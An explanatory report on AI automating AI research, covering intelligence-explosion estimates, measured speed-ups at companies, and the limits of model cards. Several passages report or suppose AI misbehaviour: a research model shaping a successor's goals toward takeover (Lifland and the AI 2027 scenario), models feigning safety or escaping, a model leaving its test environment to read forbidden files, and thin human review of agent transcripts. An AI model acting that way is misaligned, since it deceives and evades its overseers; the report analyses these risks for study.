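Economists have long found that a field needs more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. A standard way to include this is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour (human or AI), β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much extra labour helps. The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, better software also means more or better researchers, so E rises with A. Progress then accelerates if r is greater than 1. If r is below 1, each improvement adds less research effort than the next one requires, and progress slows.

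Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that r was probably above 1, because software had improved faster than the number of researchers had grown. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gave central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. It used counts of published papers as a rough measure of research effort, and its ranges for two of the areas included values below 1.

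Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three areas to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that AI already does all the research. On these assumptions, software efficiency would first double in about 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

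This calculation is quite sensitive to its assumptions. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, which seems generous, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli allows the pace to double at most. If we keep r the same but lower λ to 1, the 17 months become about 23.

Computing power, which Chan and colleagues deliberately leave out of their calculation, makes a bigger difference. Ho and Whitfill estimated that about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on computing and only a third on people. If that means extra labour counts for only a third as much, all their estimates of r fall below 1. The same data can therefore support either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how heavily research relies on computing power.

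### Would a company run out of computing power?

If a model could do a top researcher's job, a company could use it to do the work of many researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day. If a day's research takes roughly 500,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that such a model would cost no more to run than today's models.

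All those AI researchers would also need computing power to test their ideas, which could limit how much they speed up progress. Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where labour is a fairly poor substitute for equipment. Davidson calculates that if AI research were similar, progress could never be more than about six times faster than today, no matter how many brilliant AI researchers a company added. Other estimates from the wider economy would put the limit between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

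Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. AI researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early, and a washing machine factory has no obvious way to do the same. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs matter, because many ideas work at a small scale and fail at a large one. More efficient algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, since the biggest models grow as well. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips and so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments.

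This is a good reply, but Anson Ho's later work weakens it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho argues that some of the most important inventions save more computing power the more of it a company uses. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. So some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas may come from running a few old ideas on ever more chips. In that case, we can learn little from the past decade about what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing.

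Ho cautions that the experiments were tiny by industry standards, and that better training data may explain much of the progress instead. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article by University of Chicago researchers, supports Ho's argument. It finds that the largest past advances needed a great deal of computing power to develop and confirm.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how readily labour can replace computing power in AI research. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024, so they looked at how far the companies had shifted their spending from people to chips. Their estimate is a number that is above 1 if labour can readily replace computing power and below 1 if it can't. It was 2.58 when they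 counted computing power directly, but about zero when they counted how many near-frontier experiments that computing power could buy.

The study had only 27 data points, and some of its inputs were guesses. One was that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That guess may be badly wrong, because Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The study is more useful for showing what the disagreement depends on than for resolving it.

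The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software within a year, without new hardware. Ho leans against an intelligence explosion but still puts the chance of a similar gain at about 15%.

The risks of internal use also don't require a gain nearly that large. Even with Epoch's manufacturing figure, Davidson's formula implies that a hundredfold increase in research labour would make progress about four times faster, which would shorten a 12-month generation to 3 months, at least for a while. In practice, companies are also still buying chips, and better models help them raise the money. Raising money is the one part of the process that usually depends on outsiders, but Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies get most of their funding from investors, so they don't necessarily need to sell the newest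 model to keep expanding.

Training time may limit how much AI can speed up development. Ho and Whitfill note that even an infinite number of star researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Chan and colleagues say a large training run can take three months or more. If a 12-month generation includes a three-month run that nobody can shorten, the overall speed-up can't exceed fourfold, even if everything else takes no time. Forethought's report on automation suggests that more efficient algorithms would shorten these runs, and a company can also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody has shown how far either approach can go.

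### What would show that the loop is sustaining itself?

Companies already take the first step of the loop by using their models for research. They can measure, at least in principle, whether this makes research faster overall. The least certain step is the last, in which a better model must speed up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues quantify this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They estimate that making software about 2.7 times more efficient raises a model's score by 6.5 points, and that in the past, efficiency grew about as fast as research effort. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point therefore has to increase research output by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

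They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared in early 2025. The estimate relies on a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues consider too high. By this measure the loop was not yet sustaining itself. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which models became much more useful, so the latest models may well be closer to 15%. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that the loop will cross the threshold soon.

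Even then, AI might not improve equally at everything. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work. An AI company could end up with models that are extraordinary at programming but only somewhat better than earlier models at running a business or doing laboratory biology. This would limit some dangers, but an agent also needs programming skill to break into other people's computers.

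### How a research model could shape its successor

If a model does most of the work of creating its successor, it may influence the successor's goals, as well as its abilities and how quickly it is developed. The most important time for safety might then be before the dangerous model exists, and long before its release.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a two-step cycle in *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026). First, a company internally uses an AI that does AI research on its own and develops a more capable AI. Second, the company releases the more capable AI to the public. If that AI is able to take over the world and has the goal of doing so, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it for AI research and the cycle repeats.

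Lifland argues that thorough testing before release would probably come too late to prevent the disaster in the second step, because the AI that did the research in the first step has already determined its successor's goals. The same would apply if the research model were secretly loyal to a few people at the company. Lifland places the takeover after release because an AI still confined to a company would need to be even more capable to seize power. If an AI could seize power from inside the company, the takeover could happen before the release tests were run.

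Lifland illustrates the argument with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project. In the story, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which does not share its developers' goals. By December, Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any human, and company and government leaders defer to it. The public has only much older models and does not realise what is happening. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030. By then it is too late to intervene, and people would have needed to act when Agent-4 began its research.

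The scenario shows how the steps might fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will, because Agent-4's goals and its success were written into the story.

The argument holds only if several things are true. The first is that AI does enough of the research, with little enough human checking, to influence the result. Companies know far more than outsiders about whether this is the case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build a successor without any human intervention, though it might be able to soon (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). A model could have some influence on its successor much earlier than that, for instance by writing the training data or grading the successor's answers.

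The research model must also have lasting goals that differ from its developer's. The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence for this, since the agents mostly seem to have been trying to finish a task or get a good score. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could unknowingly use a scheming model to do its research.

Even a research model that tried to pass on its goals might not be able to. AI developers can't yet reliably give a model exactly the goals they intend, and a research model would face much the same difficulty while also having to hide what it was doing. Researchers could test this on small models by asking one to influence another's training and checking whether the influence lasts and whether reviewers notice. Lifland's essay cites no experiment of this kind.

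A research model could do harm without planning to, by grading carelessly or producing training data that rewards cheating. This scenario requires fewer assumptions than one in which the model plans the harm. Its successor might then behave worse and be slightly worse at noticing the same faults in the model after that. A careful and honest research model could also improve later models, since it might catch mistakes that human researchers missed.

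Finally, people must fail to correct the problem before release. Lifland gives four reasons to expect this failure if the AI is capable of taking over. The AI could pretend to be safe, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Competition would push the company to release such a useful AI, and if the company still refused, the AI might escape or somebody might steal it. These are predictions about an AI that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check them directly. They are fairly convincing for an AI that is better than people at almost everything, but much less so for the clumsy agents METR studied in early 2026.

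Lifland tentatively concludes that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. Otherwise, research continues at full speed while the public falls further behind. But release can spread the same feedback loop to rival companies, which can use the model for their own research or train their models on its answers. Several companies may then speed up instead of one, which Lifland considers plausibly the biggest argument for delaying release.

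## How much is AI already speeding up AI research inside companies?

Nobody has directly measured the research speed-up. That would take two identical companies, one using AI in its research and one not. Researchers have instead timed people at work, compared models with human experts, and tracked how quickly new models improve. The companies also publish their own figures. Some are startling, but it is often unclear what they measure.

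### Timing software developers

The best-known trial, which METR ran in 2025, is now mostly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still thought it had cut their time by about 20%.

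The 19% figure comes from early-2025 tools, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of late-2026 agents. The mistaken self-assessment matters more today, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies comes from asking staff how much AI helps them.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on how AI speeds up developers, but the results likely understate the benefit. Many programmers kept certain tasks out of the study because they no longer wanted to do them without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

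### Choosing experiments

Research also involves deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement separately from coding.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research problems on topics such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described an experiment in words to a second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported the results. The model then planned its next experiment, and the cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts worked through the same AI assistant with the same budget. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the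 standard for the models.

The main measure is how much chip time a model needs to match the expert's score. If the expert's final score takes the expert 40 hours and the model 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

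This matters to the dispute about whether AI researchers would run out of computing power. Someone who needs half as much chip time to reach the same result effectively has twice as many chips, at least for this kind of work.

The newest models reach good answers much sooner, but the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, has not started improving faster. It doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

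The tasks were also unusually easy to score, which typically took under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Models were also worse than the experts at recognising when a result was due to luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was luck.

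Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts produced none either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for either to invent something new.

Models look weaker when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals anticipated the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind it on concrete methods.

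Both of these tests score a model on how well it agrees with people, so a good idea that nobody else had would lower its score. TasteVal's scores were based on the results of running the experiment, so they are better evidence, though about a narrower skill.

### What the companies report

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August, and Anthropic says AI "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives an older figure for Google, where AI generated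 50% of new code.

AI is clearly doing a great deal of the work, but none of these numbers measures how much faster research is going. A company whose AI writes 90% of its code might be producing ten times as much code as before, or the same amount while its engineers spend their days reviewing it. Agent workdays measure the time agents spend working, including time spent on approaches that fail. We also can't conclude that Google is behind Anthropic, because each company chooses its own measures.

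Companies can ask staff directly about the speed-up, as in the survey where Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, but the answers are unreliable. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

Perhaps the strongest public claim came in September, when Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He can see data that outsiders can't, and he was arguing for slower development, which makes the claim seem less like a boast. But his company, Anthropic, also benefits when investors believe its models are improving quickly, and he gave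 no number that anyone could check.

### Why faster tasks need not mean equally faster progress

Waiting for people seems to be one bottleneck at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Even an infinitely fast model could shorten such a session by only about a fifth.

The company could save far more time by letting agents carry on without waiting, so the easiest way to speed up research may be to supervise it less. People already see little of what the agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50 of them. But people still set the overall direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

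Time saved on a task can also exaggerate the benefit. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to make a chart that would have taken an engineer a day. The engineer may report saving a day, but might not have made the chart at all without AI.

AI research may be getting harder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that companies need more automation just to keep up their current pace. If so, AI could be contributing a great deal without visibly speeding up research.

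In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The drop in TasteVal scores when the scoring method was hidden is a small piece of evidence for this gap.

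AI companies are a difficult case, however, for the argument that how soon AI has effects depends on how quickly organisations adapt. They understand the tools better than anyone, can reorganise faster than a hospital or a ministry, and can give a new model to their own researchers without a customer's approval. If the argument is right, the effects may well appear inside these companies long before anywhere else.

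### OpenAI's pretraining record

Instead of adding up faster tasks, one can ask whether the models themselves are improving faster. One measure is pretraining loss, which tells us how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers also call this score log-perplexity.

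In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the company's results in November and acknowledged that they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of them: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms of perplexity, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the third model about 47%.

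In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Each further reduction in loss normally takes more computing power than the last, so one would expect the decline to slow.

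The ratio is so large partly because loss was falling so slowly before, so it doesn't mean that AI is progressing seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved enormously over that period, mostly through work done after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own falling loss curve, also stresses that loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning.

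Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither of two broader capability indices bends where OpenAI's loss does. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use the chance to write longer answers.

The data also have some weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came too early to cause a break in 2026, but it could have hidden some earlier progress, in which case the true ratio would be less than seven.

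Even if the acceleration is real, the trend doesn't show that AI caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, progress sped up because the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human ideas, and used computing power it couldn't exploit before. gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, but considers it the default that other explanations must improve on.

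Better data is another possible explanation. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports small-scale experiments in which improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 made pretraining 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI can help write and filter data, but people can also collect better data without it, and the loss curve would look the same either way. Pachocki says an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that most of AI's contribution is still ahead.

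### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation inside Anthropic has come closest to answering this question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

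METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests.

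*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

This suggests that AI speeds up research by a factor of roughly 1.7. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would now be 1.2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. Using METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 for the new pace gives speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.1. At 1.7, a generation of models that would take 12 months without AI takes about seven. The true value may be slightly higher, because this calculation ignores any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

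The 80% figure is the weakest part. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that nobody credited coding agents then. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar, so it may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first part of this argument. It found that an earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning, and did not appear in an index built on a test that gives models few attempts and no outside tools.

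METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It disagrees with nostalgebraist about what has happened since. A one-off gain from a new training method should make Anthropic's scores rise along a steeper but straight line, whereas growing help from AI should make the line keep curving upwards. Another year or so of scores might distinguish the two.

Readers can do little to check METR's assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

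The exact figure matters because Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. In its autumn filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it might meet the threshold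 imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that review, thinks it already has.

### The missing comparison

We can be fairly confident that AI now does most of the coding at Anthropic, and that on small, easily scored problems the best models choose experiments at least as efficiently as experts. Anthropic's models are probably also improving faster than they were in early 2025. Nobody outside the companies can say with any confidence how much slower progress would be without AI. For OpenAI and Google, there isn't even a published estimate comparable to METR's.

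*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track, among other things, how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes on capital instead of labour. These figures would show how far automation has gone, but not how much it has sped up research, because they wouldn't separate its effect from the effects of extra chips, better data or a backlog of good ideas.

A company could get a better estimate of the speed-up by giving each new model to its research teams in random order, a few weeks apart, and comparing what the teams achieve with the same computing power. Nobody would have to give up AI altogether, which was the obstacle in METR's study of programmers. It would still be hard to judge a team's research over a few weeks, and the waiting teams would benefit from the others' discoveries, so the comparison would probably understate the speed-up. A company that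 believed its newest model gave it a large advantage would also be reluctant to make some of its researchers wait.

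## Why might a model card published at release fall short?

For people outside an AI company, a model card is usually the first detailed account of a new model, and sometimes the only one. This is a demanding use of a format that began as a kind of label. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2018 as short documents to accompany trained models. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, they wanted a card to give details of the model, its intended use, the data behind its test results, and ethical considerations. A programmer considering someone else's model could read the card to find out what the model was suitable for.

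AI companies later adopted the format for much more capable systems. *System Cards Go Hard*, a blog post by the software company Promptfoo, tentatively traces the first system card to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and says OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. When Claude 2 was its newest model, Anthropic promised in *Model reporting and information sharing* to publish a card with every future release.

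The cards then grew very long. In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, nearly three times the length of its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 had 319 pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* is a long commentary on that card, but its reviewer admitted to skipping parts of the card.

### What a 2026 card contains

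Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is shorter, at about 210 pages, and begins with the most serious risks. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons by having specialists develop attack scenarios with it and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts who might design a new one. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

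Later parts of the card cover hacking, harmful requests, and attacks that hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. In a long assessment of alignment, Anthropic looked for lying, cheating and attempts to escape from test environments. Another part covers the model's welfare, and about 40 pages report its scores in areas such as programming, science and office work.

Little of this concerns internal use. About four pages cover how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, and roughly two cover what the company's monitoring found when staff used the new model.

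### The card arrives after the work has begun

Employees have usually been working with a model for weeks by the time the public can read its card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before the November release, the model helped engineers complete software migrations (moving a program to a new language or system) that would otherwise have been infeasible. Any mistakes it made may well have been in working software before any outsider read about the model's weaknesses.

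Late testing and late publication are separate problems. A company can test a model before staff use it widely, as METR recommended, and still withhold the results until release. Anthropic already tests several snapshots during training, although it bases its final judgement about risk on the version it intends to release. Early testing helps the company decide how to use a model safely, but outsiders who read the results six weeks into internal use cannot question the decision before that use begins.

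Release can also determine when a company has to strengthen its protections. Under Anthropic's safety policy in 2025, a model's test results determined how well the company had to guard the weights, but the company had to run the tests only before release. Thieves could have taken the weights between training and the tests. This arrangement is reasonable if security is already good enough for a model somewhat more capable than the last one tested, and if progress is slow enough that new models stay within that margin.

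### Some models never get a card

A company that publishes model cards only at release won't publish one for a model it never releases. For example, OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. If the attack had failed quietly, the public might not have known that the model existed.

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview was a partial exception. WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card Findings*, an AI vendor's review of the card, found nothing equivalent from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The exception was only partial because Anthropic's outside partners were customers it had to inform, and a model that only employees can use has no such customers.

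When a model does get a card, the results may describe a version that staff don't use. Fable 5.1 comes with filters that pass some requests about cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and some about biology or AI research to Claude Opus 5. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker tried to hijack the model while it was writing code. The attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time, but the filters had passed 95% of the requests to Opus 4.8. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

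Anthropic explains all this in the card, and the 9.26% is a fair figure for customers, who get the same mixture of models, but it would be a poor guide to how the new model behaves on its own. The filter on AI research is a bigger obstacle to studying internal use, because it may prevent outsiders from trying the public model on the work that Anthropic's researchers want it for. The substitution presumably doesn't apply to those researchers.

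The card also mixes results from several versions of the model, some of which the public will never use. Many of the biology tests, for example, used an earlier helpful-only version instead of the final one.

### The risk also depends on the company

Two companies with identical models could honestly publish the same test results even if one was taking a much greater risk. The more cautious company might keep the model off the internet and have an engineer read every change it makes to important code, while the other gives it an administrator's password and checks a sample of its work at the end of the month.

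Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its September card, writing that its alignment tests mostly concern the model itself and that changes in behaviour caused by its apps or by outside safeguards are "not our focus". It also says its automated audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and tasks with several agents, the conditions in which OpenAI's models caused the most trouble in the summer of 2026. Anthropic adds that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught several recent problems, including one in which the new model got out of its test environment and read files it should not have been able to reach.

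Risk can change without a new model. In the same card, Anthropic rated the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It had become less certain after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, as it had already explained in its August risk report. If Anthropic had published only model cards, readers would not have learned of this change until the next release.

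That is partly why Anthropic publishes two kinds of document. Its risk reports cover all its models together and describe its protections in depth, while each model card describes how one new model changes the assessment. A reader who has only the card is missing most of the assessment it updates.

### The company chooses what to include

In his September essay on slowing AI development, Amodei argued for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. One of his reasons was that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes this remark and points out that a company's account can be incomplete even if the company doesn't lie, since its own employees decide where the account stops.

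Companies leave information out for several reasons, some better than others. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures item by item, gave Anthropic zero for refusing to name its main public sources of training data, information the company said was proprietary. Security can be a better reason. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a GovAI article, that a list of the signals a company monitors could help attackers avoid them. But a company can cite either reason when it is really avoiding embarrassment, and readers have no way to check.

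Some omissions are hard to notice. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, which includes staying within an agreed scope and pausing to ask for approval. Chan found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discussed isolated test environments and avoiding destructive actions, but did not clearly include a test of whether the model paused when it should. Whether it does is one of the more important things to know about an agent with access to a company's own computers.

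Chan proposes that developers report, for each behaviour in their published descriptions, either a test or a reason for not having one. This would make gaps easier to see. Chan acknowledges that it might also tempt companies to promise less, because vague promises are easier to keep.

Companies also differ a great deal in how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what seven developers had reported about biological and chemical risks. It found more than ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, with human and AI performance for comparison, and none for DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model. A reader could easily come away more worried about Claude simply because Anthropic had disclosed more.

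### Rushed cards and late ones

A company about to release a model is usually in a hurry. The launch is complicated, competitors may be about to launch too, and any unfinished task can hold up everyone else. If a government makes a new safety report a condition of release, the staff responsible will be under enormous pressure to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to help. This is probably the strongest practical objection to tying every new transparency requirement to release, and it applies even to companies that want to do the job well.

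There is little public evidence of how often tight deadlines make evaluations worse. Chan mentions that they could, but gives no example. Anthropic corrected its Fable 5 card two days after publication because it had put the wrong model's name on several figures and misreported the setting at which the model did best on one test. Those errors are small, and a 319-page document would probably contain a few no matter how long anyone spent on it. A more substantial error persisted through more than one card. Gray Swan, which runs security tests for Anthropic, had labelled some results "without thinking" when the models had reasoned before answering. A change in a default setting caused the error, and a less hurried check might or might not have caught it.

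Haste is most likely to damage a model card by causing omissions, which would not appear in a list of corrections. A tester who runs out of time doesn't follow up a strange result, and the published card has one fewer finding.

Without a firm deadline, a company may publish a model card late. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that there was still none on 9 April, a week after a spokesperson had told them that one was "forthcoming". Google said it had tested the model before release. But in 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all its major new models, including their safety tests and limitations, and it made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI also published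 the card for its Deep Research system weeks after launching it in 2025.

Because of the delay, users had access to a very capable model for weeks without the developer's account of its dangers. Google's staff had the model even before release, so the delay also lengthened the time they had it without a published account. The promises were voluntary, and Google launched the model despite missing the date.

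Google had published safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro by July, when the Future of Life Institute judged its reporting on biological and chemical risks moderately detailed. Anthropic now publishes a card with each release, and its November card for Fable 5.2 came out early enough for a detailed outside review two days after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York law already require frontier developers to publish system cards.

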